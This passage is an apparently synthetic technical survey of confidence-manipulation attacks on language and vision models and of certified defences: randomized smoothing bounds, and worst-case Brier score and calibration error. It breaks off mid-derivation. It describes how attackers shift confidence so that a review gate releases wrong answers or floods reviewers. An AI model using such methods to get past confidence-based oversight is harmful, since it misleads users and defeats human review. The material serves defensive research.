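# Detecting and certifying against confidence manipulation in language models

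## What confidence manipulation is and what a defence must show

A language model's confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its answer is to be right. Many systems accept answers with high confidence and withhold answers with low confidence or send them to a person. Confidence manipulation is an attack that aims to raise or lower this estimate. In the strict case, the attacker alters the input so that the model gives the same answer with a different confidence, and checking only the answers does not reveal the attack.

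Research on confidence manipulation grew out of work on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. According to *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024), *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) was the first paper to treat attacks on confidence as a separate problem. Most of the mathematics of defence also concerns classifiers, whose confidence is the probability of the top label. A language model's confidence can come from three places.

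### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every candidate for the next token. Token-probability confidence is calculated from these probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85.

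Sampling-based confidence needs only the text of the replies. If the system asks the same question ten times and seven replies name the same drug, the confidence in that drug is 0.7. The idea in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is that a confident model should repeat its answer, but a model can also repeat a mistake. Verbal confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks for a probability along with the answer, and a reply of "80%" counts as 0.8.

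An uncertainty estimator is any procedure that produces a confidence for an answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 of them on medical diagnosis. Sixteen need access to the model's internals, such as its token probabilities, and 11 use only the replies. The difference matters because the developers of many proprietary models do not make token probabilities public (*Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, 2025). Ren and colleagues found that no estimator was consistently best. Some verbal methods did better than the others on two of the three medical datasets and clearly worse on the third.

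None of the three sources is very good even without an attacker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from the science benchmark GPQA and found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers and 0.21 for verbal confidence. The sample is small and the confidence intervals are wide, but neither signal was reliable enough to be the only basis for withholding answers.

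Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer when they read its token probabilities. Mean token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by confidence also changed. AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Even without an attack, changing the preceding text moved the mean confidence of fixed answers by more than half the scale.

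### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model is well calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with confidence 0.7, seven in ten are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

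$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In a set of ten answers, five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.1. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are right, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $z_n$ and the correctness $c_n$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

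$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(c_n-z_n)^2$$

For the same ten answers, a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, a wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81, a right one at 0.6 adds 0.16 and a wrong one at 0.6 adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

ECE and the Brier score can disagree. Suppose the model gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten are right, so the ECE falls to zero, but confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score worsens from 0.225 to 0.24. A defence could get a perfect ECE by freezing confidence at the average accuracy, which is one reason to ask for both.

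A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier whose confidence is always 0.5. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 whether its accuracy is 1 or 0.

### One gate, attacked in two directions

A medical question-answering system might release an answer if its confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise send it to a human reviewer. An attacker who lowers the confidence of a correct answer from 0.92 to 0.55 gives the reviewer unnecessary work. An attacker who raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.55 to 0.92 causes the system to release it without review. Neither attack changes the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

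The effect on a day's work depends on how many confidence scores the attacker can change. Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly. Before the attack, 700 right answers and 20 wrong ones have confidence above the threshold. The table gives the extreme cases, where the attacker moves every right answer below the threshold, every wrong answer above it, or both.

| | No attack | Right answers lowered | Wrong answers raised | Both |
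|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 280 | 980 | 100 | 800 |
| Released without review | 720 | 20 | 900 | 200 |
| Share of released answers that are right | 97% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the third column the gate does harm, because the answers it releases are right 78% of the time, while releasing every answer would give 80%. The attack does show up in the calibration measures. If the attacker moves the six right answers in the earlier set of ten to 0.55 and the four wrong ones to 0.92, the ECE rises from 0.15 to about 0.64 and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.46. But an operator can compute either measure only after learning which answers were right, and by then the answers have gone out.

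Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) produced this failure on real models in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on three benchmarks. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and they discarded any altered image that changed the answer by even one token. Their gate used the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output, and they set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected before the attack. For one combination, on a test pool that was half right and half wrong, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182. When the attack targeted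 the gate directly, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the gate for all twelve combinations.

The harm can extend beyond individual answers. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which just a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust in a system. Emde and colleagues describe how an attacker can shut down a service without causing any wrong answers, because an operator who monitors calibration sees it collapse and withdraws the model.

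### The attack as an optimisation problem

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack changes the confidence as much as possible, within a limit on how far the input may move, while the predicted label stays the same. Write $x$ for the input, $\gamma$ for the change to it, $F$ for the predicted label and $z$ for the confidence:

$$\max_{\|\gamma\|\le\epsilon} \; s\,\bigl[z(x+\gamma)-z(x)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\gamma)=F(x)$$

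The sign $s$ is −1 if the model's answer is right and +1 if it is wrong, so the attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. An ordinary adversarial attack has the same radius but the opposite aim, because it succeeds only when the label changes.

The attacker computes how the confidence responds to each pixel and changes the image in small steps in the harmful direction. Emde and colleagues report that Galil and El-Yaniv shrink the step whenever the next one would change the label. The version by Emde and colleagues stops instead. It also works on the whole set of label probabilities and can be set to push every confidence up or every confidence down. Against a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised the calibration error from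 3.70% to 47.23% without changing accuracy. No pixel changed by more than 2/255 of its full range.

The formula assumes an attacker who knows which answers are right, since $s$ depends on it, but some attacks don't need that knowledge. Someone who only wants to flood the reviewers can set $s$ to −1 for every question. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker with no answer key, who used the model's unattacked confidence as a guide and pushed high values down and low values up. They tested this on two of their seven ways of reading confidence, and AUROC ended between 0.26 and 0.46, below chance in all twelve combinations. The attack is far stronger with the answer key, where the median AUROC was 0.09 or lower, but in both cases the gate tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

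### Why a guarantee on the answer is not enough

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about the model's output for every input within the perturbation radius. The best-known certificates for large classifiers come from randomized smoothing, which averages the model's output over many randomly altered copies of the input. These certificates cover the label, but *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) points out that most such methods provide no information about the confidence. An attacker may therefore still be able to change the confidence without changing the label.

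With $K$ options the probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$. The label stays the same as long as its probability remains the largest. With four options, the probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 select the first option, and so do 1, 0, 0 and 0. A certificate on the label therefore allows any confidence from just above 0.25 to 1, a range that includes the threshold of 0.8 in the medical example.

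Obadinma and colleagues work out the worst case for a whole set of answers. Let $q$ be the accuracy. The attacker pushes each right answer down to $1/K$, which leaves a gap of $1-1/K$, and each wrong answer up to 1, which leaves a gap of 1. The ECE is then

$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)+(1-q)=1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, the upper bound is 0.8, even if every label has a valid certificate. A real attacker with a small radius may achieve much less.

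Language models leave more room for manipulation than the four-option case suggests. When a model writes freely, $K$ at each step is the size of its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, so the most likely token can have a probability close to zero. The same argument applies to sampling-based confidence, because the most common of $K$ answers can hold anywhere from barely more than $1/K$ of the samples to all of them. Verbal confidence has no lower limit, since a model can write "B, 5%" as easily as "B, 95%". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on this kind of confidence.

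Limiting changes to the probabilities of all tokens, not just the top one, did not close the gap in a test by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. They rejected any attack step that moved the full next-token distribution by more than 0.2 nats (a unit of difference between distributions) at any position in the answer. An average of 62% of the damage remained for a confidence score that a small trained classifier (a probe) reads from the model's hidden states.

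### Three kinds of defence and five questions

A defender can certify the model's confidence by computing bounds that it cannot leave while the input stays within the radius. A defender can also try to prevent the manipulation from working, either by training the model on attacked inputs (adversarial training) or by rewriting or cleaning each input before the model sees it (input purification). A third option is to leave the confidence unprotected and try to detect tampering, for example by comparing several uncertainty estimators that an attacker would find hard to shift at the same time.

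Claims for all three kinds need the same scrutiny, starting with exactly what the defence bounds or detects. A certificate that one answer's confidence stays between 0.3 and 0.95 may be valid, but it doesn't help a gate with a threshold of 0.8, because the confidence could still fall on either side. Similarly, a bound on the average error over a thousand answers does not guarantee a small error on the answer for a particular patient.

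The attacker's identity and access also matter. The attacker may be a user who edits a prompt, someone who planted a trigger during training, or the provider of the model itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of access by having a second, independent model judge answers. Averaged over twelve pairs of models, the second model's AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 when the attacker had access only to the answering model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had its gradients, which show which change to the input moves the score most.

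A result for image classifiers is at best a reason to try the method on language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and its input can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes a word or a character at a time and a free-form answer has no fixed list of options.

A defence can take computing time, reduce accuracy, or make the confidence itself less useful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes to resist their attack and found a trade-off between resistance and performance on clean images. With one model and benchmark, the most lightly protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Training that raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385, still below chance, lowered it to 0.629 on clean images. They trained only small probes on top of frozen models, so retraining a whole model might do better.

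The last question is whether anyone tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In partial tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, randomized smoothing appeared to work against images prepared for the undefended model but failed once the attack took the smoothing into account.

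## A certified bound on the confidence of one prediction

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier's confidence as well as its label. Kumar and colleagues showed how to do this for image classifiers, building on the label certificate that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Even an adaptive attack cannot break either certificate within its perturbation radius.

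### Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Cohen and colleagues make many noisy copies of the image by adding to each number a random amount drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

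Suppose 90% of an image's noisy copies get the label "cat". If an attacker changes the image slightly, its noisy copies come from nearly the same distribution as before, so the vote cannot change much. The noise is much larger than the attack it protects against. Cohen and colleagues measure the attack by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attack of size 1 could change a single pixel by the full 255 steps of the usual brightness scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

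Let $p_A$ be the vote share of the top label and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. The smoothed label cannot change as long as the attack is smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If all the votes go to the top two labels, the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In that case, the radius is 1.28$\sigma$ when the top label gets 90% of the votes.

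The proof uses only the base classifier's vote shares, so the method works for large neural networks, which are too complicated for most other certificates. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any larger attack there is some base classifier with the same shares whose smoothed label changes. The formula can still greatly underestimate the radius for a particular classifier. They constructed one whose smoothed label never changes at any distance, although the formula gives it a radius arbitrarily close to zero. An image with a small certified radius may therefore still be hard to attack.

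### Why the guarantee holds only with a stated probability

Nobody can calculate a neural network's exact vote shares, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new copies to estimate its share. From the second sample they calculate a lower limit that is below the true share with probability 99.9%, and they use this limit in place of $p_A$ in the formula. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the label, the lower limit is about 0.897.

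For each image, the chance of certifying a radius that is too large is at most $\alpha = 0.001$. Certifying 10,000 images could therefore produce up to ten false certificates on average.

Even when the vote is unanimous, the true share may be less than 1, so the sample size limits the radius. The limits below follow from Cohen and colleagues' formula with $\alpha$ = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on the true share | Largest radius |
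|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50$\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46$\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20$\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81$\sigma$ |

The procedure abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by changing the image so that the top label gets just over half of the votes and the runner-up just under half. The label certificate still holds, but the system declines to answer. The attacker has lowered the confidence without changing the label, as in the medical example. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a variant of the theorem could certify a margin between the two labels.

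### The bound from the average score

Kumar and colleagues certify both the average score of a label over the noisy copies and the margin between the average scores of two labels. A label's score is the probability that the base classifier assigns to it. The derivation below is for the average score.

When the attacker moves the image by a distance $R$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender knows the average score $p$ before the move but not how the scores vary from place to place, so the defender has to allow for the worst arrangement of scores with that average.

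In that arrangement, the score is 1 wherever the ratio of the original cloud's density to the shifted cloud's density is above a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on the position along the direction of the attack, so the boundary between the two regions is a flat plane perpendicular to that direction. The construction comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, and Cohen and colleagues use it for labels.

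Let $t$ be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of the attack, measured from the original image in units of $\sigma$. For the original image, $t$ follows a standard normal distribution. If the score is 1 for $t$ up to $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and 0 beyond it, the average is exactly $p$, as required. After the attack, the centre of the cloud lies at $t=R/\sigma$, so the plane is closer to the centre by that amount. The share of copies that still score 1 is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$, and no arrangement with the average $p$ can give a lower average. Putting the zeros on the far side of the original image gives the upper bound. Together, for any altered image $x'$ within distance $R$,

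$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\;p(x')\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $R=\sigma$, the plane starts 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. After the attack it is 0.28 away, and 61% of the cloud is still on the side with score 1. The upper bound is $\Phi(2.28)$, or 0.99, so the smoothed confidence stays between 0.61 and 0.99.

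The same formula gives the radius within which the confidence stays above a threshold $c$, which is $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(c))$. For $p$ = 0.9 and the medical gate's threshold of 0.8, the radius is 0.44$\sigma$. For a threshold of 0.5, it is 1.28$\sigma$, the same as the radius of the label certificate for a 90% vote. The certified radius for the label can therefore be almost three times the certified radius for passing the gate.

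A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues noted that this simple bound follows directly from a lemma that Salman and colleagues published in 2019. The reviewer saw the bound that uses more than the average as the main contribution.

### The bound from the whole distribution of scores

The simple bound allows for a classifier that scores 1 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. But the defender has already run the classifier on those copies and can check whether the scores follow this pattern. If half of the copies scored 1.0 and the other half 0.8, the average would still be 0.9, but no copy would have scored 0, so the worst case behind the simple bound would be impossible.

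To use this information, the second bound by Kumar and colleagues divides the scores into levels $0=s_0<s_1<\dots<s_n$. Let $q_j$ be the share of noisy copies that score at least $s_j$. The event "this copy scores at least $s_j$" either happens or does not, so the argument with the plane applies to each share separately. Adding up the shares, each weighted by the height of its level, gives

$$p(x')\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_j)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

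In the example, every noisy copy scores at least 0.8, and half of them score 0.2 more. At $R=\sigma$, the share scoring at least 0.8 stays at 100%. Gaussian noise can reach any point of the input space, so if every noisy copy scores at least 0.8, practically every possible input does too. The share scoring 0.2 more can fall from 50% to $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%. The lower bound is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.83, instead of 0.61.

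The table compares the two bounds for this example at several radii.

| Radius | Interval from the average | Interval from the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25$\sigma$ | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 0.5$\sigma$ | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| 2$\sigma$ | 0.24 to 0.999 | 0.80 to 0.995 |

The more similar the noisy copies' scores are, the more their distribution improves the bound. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a label that scores 0.55 on every copy. The bound from the average alone falls below 0.5 at a radius of 0.13$\sigma$ and reaches 0.19 at $R=\sigma$. The bound from the distribution stays at 0.55 at every radius, because an attacker cannot lower a score that is the same everywhere. If the scores are all 0 or 1, the two bounds are the same.

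These figures assume that the defender knows the shares exactly. In practice the defender estimates them from a sample, so Kumar and colleagues subtract a margin for sampling error. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability $1-\alpha$ all the shares estimated from $m$ copies are within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2m)}$ of their true values. For 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the margin is 0.006.

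Even this small margin matters, because the share of copies that score at least 0.8 might now be 99.4% rather than 100%, and the attacker can exploit the missing 0.6%. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the lower bound from the distribution at $R=\sigma$ drops from 0.83 to 0.78, which is below the gate's threshold. The bound from the average drops only from 0.61 to 0.60. For the constant score of 0.55, the bound from the distribution now falls below 0.5 at 1.17$\sigma$, which is still about nine times the radius at which the bound from the average does.

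### How a gate can use the bounds

Once the model is deployed, the operator does not know whether an incoming image is the original or an altered version. The bounds still apply because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved the image by at most $R$, the original lies within $R$ of the received image, so the original's smoothed confidence must lie in the interval around the smoothed confidence the operator measures.

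The operator can therefore release an answer only if the lower bound is at least 0.8. With the simple bound and $R=\sigma$, this requires a measured confidence of at least 0.967. An attacker within the radius then cannot get an answer released if the answer's original smoothed confidence was below 0.8. The drawback is that honest users' answers with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.967 now go to a reviewer. If the operator only needs to cover attacks up to $0.5\sigma$, the threshold is 0.91.

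The stricter threshold does not help against an attacker who wants to flood the reviewers. At $R=\sigma$, an attack may lower the confidence of a correct answer from 0.92 to 0.66, and under the stricter threshold this answer fails the gate even without an attack. The certificate limits how far the attacker can lower the confidence, but the operator has to choose which of the two errors to guard against.

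The same reasoning protects conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels containing the right one with a probability chosen in advance. The set includes every label whose score passes a threshold, so an attacker can remove the right label by lowering its score. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, used the distribution-based bound of Kumar and colleagues to include every label that might have passed before the attack. On every dataset they tried, their sets were smaller than those of an earlier method that used only the average and had the same guarantee. They also calculated the bounds on the examples that set the threshold instead of on each new input, which was much faster for large datasets.

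### The tests and the price

Kumar and colleagues tested their bounds on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), using $\sigma$ = 0.25 and 0.50, 100,000 noisy copies per image and $\alpha$ = 0.001. On both datasets, the bound from the distribution gave significantly larger certified radii than the bound from the average. They published the share of images certified at each radius only as curves. Emde and colleagues later calculated the interval between the lower and upper bounds for 500 CIFAR-10 images at a range of noise levels and radii. The interval from the distribution was always narrower than the interval from the average.

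One reviewer objected that the experiments compared the two confidence bounds only with each other, and so gave no reason to smooth confidence scores instead of labels. The objection matters less for confidence manipulation, because a label certificate does not stop that attack at any radius.

Obadinma and colleagues tried the lower bound on only 100 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, after attacks that raised or lowered the confidence of an ordinary classifier. They concluded that it could be useful for working out how much an attack can affect a confidence. However, they designed the attacks for the ordinary classifier, not the smoothed one, so the test does not measure how much an adaptive attacker could change the smoothed confidence within the bounds.

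The table shows how much the noise reduces accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' results for 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
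| $\sigma$ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma$ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sample size. With 100,000 copies the largest possible radius is 3.81$\sigma$, so at $\sigma$ = 0.25 no image can reach a radius of 1. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, this clean accuracy fell from 83% at $\sigma$ = 0.12 to 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.50 and 47% at 1.00. A certificate that the confidence stays above 0.8 is stricter than these label certificates, but it lowers clean accuracy by the same amount because the noise is the same.

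Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on hardware from 2019. At the ImageNet rate, the 1,000 daily questions of the medical example would take about 31 hours. Faster hardware shortens the time, but each image still needs 100,000 runs of the model. Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and got 65% of the labels right, but abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

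A confidence bound can also use fewer copies, but it becomes looser. With 1,000 copies the margin for sampling error grows tenfold, to 0.062. A gate deciding whether a confidence is above 0.8 would lose much of its precision.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers the average score over noisy copies of the image. It does not protect the original classifier's confidence on the clean image, which an attacker can still move from one end of the scale to the other. To benefit from the certificate, an operator has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the model many times per input.

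The base classifier must also cope with noise. An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images and may label them badly, which lowers the smoothed scores and shrinks the certified radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. The operator of a model that somebody else trained may not be able to do this.

The radii are small compared with the size of some known attacks. The attack by Emde and colleagues changed no pixel value by more than 2/255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so changing each by the full 2/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3.0. Among the noise levels in the table, only $\sigma$ = 1.00 can reach that distance, and there the simple bound on a confidence of 0.9 has dropped to about 0.04. The attack on vision-language models by Khanmohammadi and colleagues allowed 8/255 per value, which can give a norm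 of about 12 on an image of this size. Real attacks may not use the whole allowance, but a defender who wants a guarantee has to assume that they do.

A stable confidence may still be wrong, and Kumar and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee calibration. Emde and colleagues use bounds on individual confidences to bound the calibration error over a whole dataset, and *CalCErt* (2026) does the same for medical images.

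The certified bound assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that someone who tampers with the random number generator can make a model appear up to 81 times more or less robust than it is.

Kumar et al. and Cohen et al. tested only image classifiers. Text cannot change by tiny amounts, so a defender could instead add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. But replacing a single word can move an embedding a long way, and a radius in that space does not correspond to any fixed number of changed words. Certificates for text therefore use a different kind of randomness.

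## Certified bounds on calibration over many predictions

The smoothing certificate limits how far an attacker can move one confidence. An operator auditing a model also needs to know how badly calibrated its answers could be overall if an attacker moved every confidence as far as its certificate allows. Emde and colleagues calculate this worst case exactly for the Brier score and approximately for the expected calibration error (ECE). In *CalCErt*, Leo Fillioux and colleagues look for a limit that needs no smoothing, based on how steeply a model's confidence changes around each input. Both groups worked only with image classifiers.

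### The worst-case Brier score

Emde and colleagues start from $N$ inputs with known correct answers and assume two certificates for each input: the predicted label does not change within the perturbation radius $R$, and the confidence $z_n$ stays between a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ within that radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem certifies the label, and the bounds of Kumar and colleagues give $l_n$ and $u_n$.

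Because the labels cannot change, a right answer stays right and a wrong answer stays wrong. The Brier score is an average of separate terms, one per answer, and the attacker alters each input separately. The worst case for the whole set is therefore the worst case for each term. A right answer contributes $(1-z_n)^2$, which grows as the confidence falls, so its maximum is at $l_n$. A wrong answer contributes $z_n^2$, which grows as the confidence rises, so its maximum is at $u_n$. This gives the certified Brier score:

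$$\max\,\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Bigr]$$

The table works through four answers, the first three right and the last one wrong.

| Answer | Confidence | Worst confidence within the bounds | Term before the attack | Term in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
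| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | | 0.125 | 0.285 |

The score rises from 0.125 to 0.285. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would release two right answers before the attack and only the wrong one after it.

The formula is exact given the intervals, but these come from sampling and can fail. One failure adds at most $1/N$ to the score, so if each of the two certificates fails for at most one input in a thousand, the failures add at most 0.002 on average.

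The certified Brier score covers only the answers whose label certificate reaches the radius. If 600 of 1,000 answers have such a certificate and their certified Brier score is 0.285, an operator who wants an upper limit for all 1,000 has to assign each of the other 400 the worst possible score, 1. The limit is then 0.6 × 0.285 + 0.4 = 0.571.

### Why the calibration error is harder to bound

In the formula for the ECE, each bin's weight cancels the division by the bin's size, which leaves

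$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{n\in B_m}(c_n-z_n)\Bigr|$$

A right answer with confidence $z_n$ adds a positive gap of $1-z_n$ to its bin, and a wrong answer adds a negative gap of $-z_n$. Positive and negative gaps in the same bin offset each other, so the effect of changing one answer's confidence depends on which other answers share its bin.

Suppose there are two bins, one for confidences below 0.5 and one for the rest. Before the attack, all four answers in the example are in the upper bin. Their mean confidence is 0.75 and three of the four are right, so the ECE is zero. The confidences that maximise the Brier score (0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8) are also all in the upper bin. Their mean is 0.65, so the ECE is only 0.10.

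An attacker can raise the ECE much more by lowering the wrong answer's confidence. Suppose the lower bound on that confidence is 0.4 and the attacker moves the confidence to 0.49. The wrong answer is now alone in the lower bin, where its gap of 0.49 no longer offsets the gaps of the right answers. The ECE is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.49)/4, or about 0.42. The Brier score under this attack is only 0.185, so the two measures have different worst cases.

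A tiny change in confidence can change the ECE a lot. With the right answers at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, moving the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.49 puts it in another bin and raises the ECE from 0.175 to 0.42. The ECE can also jump without fixed bins. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) describes a predictor that gives a confidence of 0.5 to two inputs, one of which always has a positive outcome and the other never. Its ECE is zero, but moving the two confidences apart by a tiny amount raises it to almost 0.5. According to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), such jumps are rare when the number of possible inputs is finite, because they can occur only at predictors that give several inputs exactly the same confidence. However, an attacker can search for these rare cases, and with fixed bins any confidence near an edge can cross it.

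Some calibration measures, such as the distance from calibration, do not jump when confidences change slightly. This distance is the smallest average change in confidence that would make a predictor perfectly calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes a proof that it rises by at most the average shift in confidence. In the example, replacing all four confidences with 0.75 gives perfect calibration at an average change of 0.10, so the distance is at most 0.10. If no confidence can move by more than 0.2, an attack cannot raise the distance above 0.30. This guarantee requires no search, but it does not limit the ECE, which is always at least as large as the distance.

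### The search as a mixed-integer program

Emde and colleagues define the certified calibration error as the largest ECE that any attack within the radius can produce on the test set. To find it, they treat the choice of bin and the choice of confidence as separate variables. The assignment $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if answer $n$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_{n,m}$ is the confidence the answer would have in that bin. They maximise

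$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{n,m}\,(c_n-z_{n,m})\Bigr|$$

under three conditions:

- Each answer goes into exactly one bin.
- Its confidence lies within both its certified interval and the edges of the bin.
- It cannot go into a bin that its interval does not reach.

The problem is a mixed-integer program because the assignments must be whole numbers and the confidences can take any value in a range. In the example, the right answers' confidences cannot fall below 0.5, so only the wrong answer can be in either bin, and there are two cases to compare. If 100 answers could each reach two bins, there would be $2^{100}$ assignments.

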